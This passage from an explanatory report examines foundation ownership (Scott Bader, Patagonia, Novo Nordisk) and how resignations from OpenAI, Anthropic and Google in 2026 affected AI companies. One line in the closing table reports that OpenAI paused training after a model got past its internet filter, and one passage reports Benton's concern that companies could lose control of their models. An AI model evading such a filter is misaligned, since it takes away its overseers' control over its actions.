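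Pinder's explanation is that principles written into the legal framework survived better than those in codes of practice. That is plausible, but some promises were also harder to keep than others. The pay limit made it harder to hire managers every year, while the weapons clause has no effect until a military customer places an order. Pinder also acknowledges that she helped write the 2010 constitution, so she had some reason to think well of it.

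Bader retired as chairman in 1965 and died in 1982. His son Godric chaired the company until 1989, and the family can still nominate a Guardian. The weapons clause was still in force 40 years after the founder's death. The promises made when WhatsApp, DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's were sold all lasted for less time, and none of the new owners wanted to keep the restrictions.

### Patagonia's two owners

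In 2022 Yvon Chouinard gave away Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company he founded, with his family's agreement. He wrote in a statement published by Patagonia that he had rejected a stock market listing because even well-meaning public companies face too much pressure for short-term gains. The family separated the voting rights from most of the company's value.

| New owner | Share of the stock | Share of the votes |
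|---|---|---|
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2% | 100% |
| Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit | 98% | None |

Patagonia pays out any profit it does not reinvest. At the time of the transfer, it expected to pay out about $100 million a year, Retail Dive reported. The company had sales of about $1 billion and a reported value of $3 billion. According to The NonProfit Times, the trust controls who sits on the board and whether the company's charter can change. The nonprofit, which is the main beneficiary, cannot vote to demand a bigger dividend, so it could not formally object if Patagonia stopped selling a profitable product.

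Some critics saw the transfer mainly as a way to avoid tax. The family did avoid the large tax bill that a sale would have brought, but Fortune (2022) noted that the family got no personal income tax deduction for its gift to the nonprofit. The family also gave up the proceeds of a sale.

Patagonia's arrangement has hardly been tested, because the people who chose the company's values are still protecting them. The family and a small group of close advisers oversee the trust, according to the Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina. The test will be harder when their successors have to decide whether to give up an important product. The trust's broad environmental purpose leaves those successors more room for interpretation than Scott Bader's clause about weapons.

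### What research on foundations measures

Most of the research on foundation ownership comes from Denmark, where foundations control some of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied them for decades. In a 1999 paper he compared the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that those owned by foundations performed about as well as the rest. This was surprising because economists expect managers to become wasteful when no owner stands to profit personally from watching them.

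In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite Thomsen's research for the claim that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of others.

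Part of that gap may exist because founders usually give a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded, often after decades in business. Suppose every company has the same chance of closing each year, and only 10 percent last 40 years. Of the companies that reach year 20, about 32 percent will reach year 40. If founders created foundations only at year 20, foundation-owned companies would appear about three times as likely as companies overall to last 40 years, even if the foundations made no difference. Researchers can compare companies of similar age, size and industry, but adjusting for a founder's unusual devotion to the business is much harder.

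Measuring success by survival also favors companies that are hard to sell. An ordinary company that a rival buys and absorbs disappears from the data, even if its owners did very well. A foundation can refuse the same offer for its own reasons, and its company then counts as a survivor.

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen studied data from 2003 to 2008 on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies. The companies performed better when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance helps a foundation act like an ordinary owner and concentrate on profit. But such a foundation may be no more willing than other owners to keep a costly restriction.

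These studies measure how long companies last and how well they perform financially. They do not track whether companies keep particular product restrictions, so a company that lasted a century after dropping all its founder's restrictions would count as a success.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation takes charge

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, shows how a foundation can use its control to speed up commercial change. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through a holding company, owns about 28 percent of the company's shares, with about 77 percent of the votes. By 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its rival Eli Lilly in the American market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak.

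In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company until 2016, began attending board meetings as an observer. In September the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, announced 9,000 job cuts.

The foundation then asked for a much wider change of directors than the board would accept. In October the board's chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors said they would leave. Sørensen argued that the board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market. In November the foundation used its votes to make him chair and elect several new directors.

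The dispute did not involve a restriction, and the foundation may have been right about the business. It was acting within its purpose, which includes giving the company's commercial and research work a stable basis. But a foundation with that purpose would have good reason to oppose a restriction that let a competitor get ahead. Like OpenAI's foundation, the foundation also has less to give away when the company does badly.

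The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI tried to use a similar power in 2023 and failed. Novo Nordisk's foundation had a much easier task, because many other shareholders also wanted the company to recover quickly and the staff did not threaten to move to a competitor. A foundation that replaced directors to hold back a profitable product would probably meet much more resistance.

### Growing without selling control

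Scott Bader and Patagonia have no outside stockholders to satisfy, but they also can't raise money by selling them shares. They have to grow mainly from profits they keep, plus whatever they can borrow. If a company's debts stay in proportion to its capital, its growth rate is roughly:

return on capital × share of profit kept

A company that starts with $1 billion, earns 20 percent a year and keeps all of it would need about 26 years to reach $117 billion, the amount Anthropic expected to keep from its stock market listing alone. Scott Bader's sales grew from about £160 million in 2010 to £252 million in 2024, or 3.3 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Its constitution also bars the directors from arranging borrowing facilities above 30 percent of the group's capital and reserves without special approval, a limit of about £30 million at the end of 2024.

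Scott Bader grew slowly but could keep its restriction, because a resin maker can stay in business without being the largest. A company developing the most advanced AI models needs far more money before it has earned much profit, and OpenAI could not raise enough from donations.

A founder who takes investors' money first may not own enough of the company to give it away later. Bader and Chouinard both waited decades to give their companies away, but they and their families still owned nearly everything when they did. Anthropic's founders own only about 10 percent of their company, and buying out everyone else at the listing price would cost about $1.3 trillion.

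Foundations can also keep control while leaving most of the economic value to other stockholders, as Novo Nordisk's and OpenAI's do. This solves much of the funding problem, but it brings back investors and employees who lose money when a restriction holds down the share price. An AI company that refused such investors could protect its restrictions as firmly as Scott Bader does, but it would probably stay too small to affect how much dangerous AI its competitors sell.

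## What founders and executives achieve by leaving

Few founders who fear their product own enough of the company to give it to a foundation. If they lose an argument over a restriction, they can quit, and so can executives and researchers who never had control. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared the choices of people unhappy with an organization, who can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice").

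People who leave can tell the public what they saw, take colleagues with them or start a competitor. They also give up access to the company's plans and any vote they had on its decisions. Hirschman worried that the members who care most about quality, and who would complain loudest if they stayed, tend to leave first. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers support a restriction and 20 of them resign over it. Support among the remaining staff falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, so executives who want to drop the restriction face less opposition.

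Hirschman also argued that complaints are more effective when the people making them could plausibly leave. OpenAI's employees showed this in November 2023 when they threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft, though their threat was aimed at directors who had tried to hold him to account.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy, and about a dozen colleagues left around the same time, and in 2021 they launched Anthropic. Several of them had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

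Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed AI models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that this would be dangerous without separate work on safety. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not the reason they left. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes more of a quarrel, over how quickly to sell access to GPT-3 and whether Altman could be trusted. These accounts are compatible, since distrust of Altman would have been a reason to think arguing with him was unproductive.

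The Amodeis gained control of a company but lost their influence over OpenAI, which went on selling GPT-3. In 2023, OpenAI's directors reportedly asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman, and he declined. If he had still worked at OpenAI, the directors might have had a successor whom the staff knew and Microsoft could accept.

Anthropic also added to the commercial pressure on OpenAI. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Anthropic was holding back Claude at the time, by its own account to avoid starting a race, but if the report is right, rumours about Claude helped start one.

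One of the most detailed criticisms comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and quit around August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that made models more capable, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helped Chinese companies, which trained their own models on Claude's answers.

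Zarkesh thinks good intentions contributed to this. If Anthropic's staff believe their company is the most responsible one, they have a moral reason to keep it ahead, and so a reason to excuse compromises on safety. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because a trustworthy competitor would weaken the case for racing it. In one of the letter's examples, Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement to keep no record of what a business customer sends to its models. According to the letter, Anthropic reversed the decision because of competition.

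The letter also gives Anthropic credit for its safety research, its work on regulation and its recent decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

Nobody can know how the years since 2020 would have gone without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google would have competed anyway, so Anthropic's founders cannot be responsible for the whole race. But there is direct evidence that Anthropic made OpenAI hurry, and much less evidence that it ever made OpenAI slow down. Anthropic did the clearest good by influencing other companies' written safety policies and by offering jobs to researchers who had lost patience with OpenAI. Jan Leike and John Schulman both moved there in 2024, which helped Anthropic's safety work and left OpenAI with fewer senior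 people to argue for caution.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind, left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, a technology investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing before that. The founders said that having a single product would protect the company's work from short-term commercial pressure.

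Investors accepted these terms. The company had no revenue, but it raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. People who pay that much expect enormous sales eventually, so the arrangement may only postpone their pressure on the company to sell.

Safe Superintelligence had no customers, but it still lost staff to rivals. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Meta then hired its chief executive, Gross, and Sutskever took over the job.

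In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because competitors had to spend much of their money on serving customers and building products. He was less sure about releasing nothing until the work was finished. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do and prepare for it. He had full control of the company, which still had no product, and was reconsidering the restriction on its merits. Nothing suggests that larger companies slowed down because Safe Superintelligence sold nothing.

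### Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had worked at Google since it bought his small company in 2013. He resigned in the spring of 2023, at 75, and told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted "very responsibly."

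Hinton's warnings reached far more people after he left Google, and his 2024 Nobel Prize widened his audience further. But he could have given some of those warnings without leaving. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and so did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who were all running AI companies. His independence mattered more in 2024, when he supported a California AI safety bill that Google and OpenAI opposed. The governor vetoed it. Google had no obvious reason to change its products after Hinton left, since he had not accused it of anything.

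### OpenAI's exit agreements

Hinton was free to criticize his former employer, but many people who left OpenAI were not. The company paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it and not to reveal that the agreement existed. In some cases it gave them only seven days to sign. If they refused, they could lose units they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales where staff turned their units into cash.

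Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He estimated that the equity he risked losing by refusing made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Because he had not promised to keep quiet, he could help expose the agreement's terms.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, with Altman's signature on them, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. He may not have read them closely, but as chief executive he was responsible for them. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their units and released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company.

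In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to drop non-disparagement agreements and protect staff who raise concerns. In July, Anthropic admitted that it had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. It said it was removing them and would let people who had signed them speak.

Protest worked unusually well here because the terms were in writing, almost nobody would defend them in public, and OpenAI lost no sales by dropping them. The change did not restrict any product, but it made speaking out easier for the next person.

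### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By September 13 they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's 2024 resignation post, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

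Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, two months short of receiving any stock. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful its technology was. He still owned equity in OpenAI, though his posts attacked both companies.

Coxon's objection in his posts was to the race itself, though he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work was real but inadequate under competitive pressure, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build superintelligence.

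Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him," then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The public may have learned as much from the people who stayed as from Coxon, but those people were responding to him, and fewer people would have paid attention if he hadn't resigned.

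Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an organization that assesses AI companies' systems from outside. Two weeks later, he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). His main complaint is secrecy. He argues that a company could lose control of its models without the public ever finding out, so voters have little reason to demand a slowdown. He calls for independent assessments and stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses. An outside evaluator can publish findings that an employee could not, but may depend on the companies for access to their models.

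David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures," which grow as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted safety standards like those for nuclear power. OpenAI said it keeps improving its safety measures.

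Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had held up nuclear power as a model for documenting safety, so Robinson was asking for something the company already accepted in principle. He doubted that people rushing from one launch to the next would take enough care. He also wrote that he was already among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. When an employee with that much experience at the company leaves, it loses much of its knowledge of earlier mistakes.

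Doubts were also spreading among people who had not quit. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside both companies, and reported that many employees no longer believed their employers' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. The sources were anonymous, so the report does not show what share of the staff agreed with them.

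### Should safety-minded people leave?

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He granted that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks, but argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He had recently addressed the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei and found their speeches very similar to his own, but he judged them by what their companies did.

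Bengio wants some of these people to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build safer AI. They would have somewhere to go if they left, and Bengio therefore has an interest in persuading them to leave. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. The sum is less than 0.2 percent of what Anthropic expected to keep from its stock market listing, so a researcher who moved to LawZero would probably have far less computing power.

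Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice. He left Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, which he could not have done as an outside critic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes his reasons and his views on safety-minded people who work at companies like Anthropic. He supports slowing AI development, but thought he might be most useful helping to decide how a widely used model behaves.

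Others at Anthropic defend staying by citing the company's argument against pausing alone. They add that a pause would help less worried rivals hire researchers who want to work on the most advanced models, and that a company that stays competitive can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy.

Anyone who owns the company's stock has a financial reason to find these arguments convincing. Carlsmith acknowledged that risk and said he would try to stay comfortable with leaving, or with the stock losing value. A reader asked why he took the equity at all, arguing that someone who evaluates a model should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe. That seems right, and a company could solve the problem by paying such people in cash.

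Staying can also change people in ways unrelated to money. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and carried on. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon described people at the AI companies similarly accepting that the race will happen and trying to make their own part of it as safe as they can. Zarkesh noticed the full extent of "my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving. People who have left can fool themselves too, since they want to believe that giving up the job was worthwhile.

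Whether to leave depends partly on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his departure took nothing directly from Anthropic's safety work. It probably didn't slow the company much either, because many people want that job. Benton and Robinson worked on safety, and a company that replaces them with less careful people becomes more dangerous. Bengio's appeal will mostly persuade people who already worry about AI. If only they leave, the companies could move nearly as fast with fewer people to object.

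### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious in the autumn of 2026, but the dates give the resignations only a little of the credit.

| Decision | Date | Relation to the resignations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | September 20 | Twelve days after Coxon resigned, but a model had just got past its internet filter |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 29 | Before Robinson's essay |
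| Anthropic postponed its next training run | Announced November 30 | Twelve weeks after Coxon resigned and four days after Zarkesh's letter |

Zarkesh's letter cannot have caused Anthropic's training delay, because a spokesperson told Mills about the delay before the letter appeared. Coxon's posts could have contributed, along with pressure from staff and the companies' own accidents. Neither company has credited a resignation with changing its plans, and they would have little reason to, since doing so might encourage others to resign.

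OpenAI also published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. AI companies normally keep these figures secret. Zarkesh calls their publication "a true olive branch," because rivals could use such figures to agree on how fast their models should improve. The letter adds that the measure might suit OpenAI's competitive position and gives only a rough idea of how much harm a model could do. Benton points out that companies that agreed to slow down together could also face antitrust claims unless governments gave them legal protection.

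Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon within a day by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In November, Coxon was still arguing for a slowdown in a public conversation at Stanford (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*).

Coxon, Benton, Zarkesh and Robinson each left separately, and their employers could carry on without any one of them. Google's staff acted together over Project Maven in 2018, as OpenAI's did over Altman's dismissal in 2023. Both groups got their way because the people they pressured still needed most of them to keep working.
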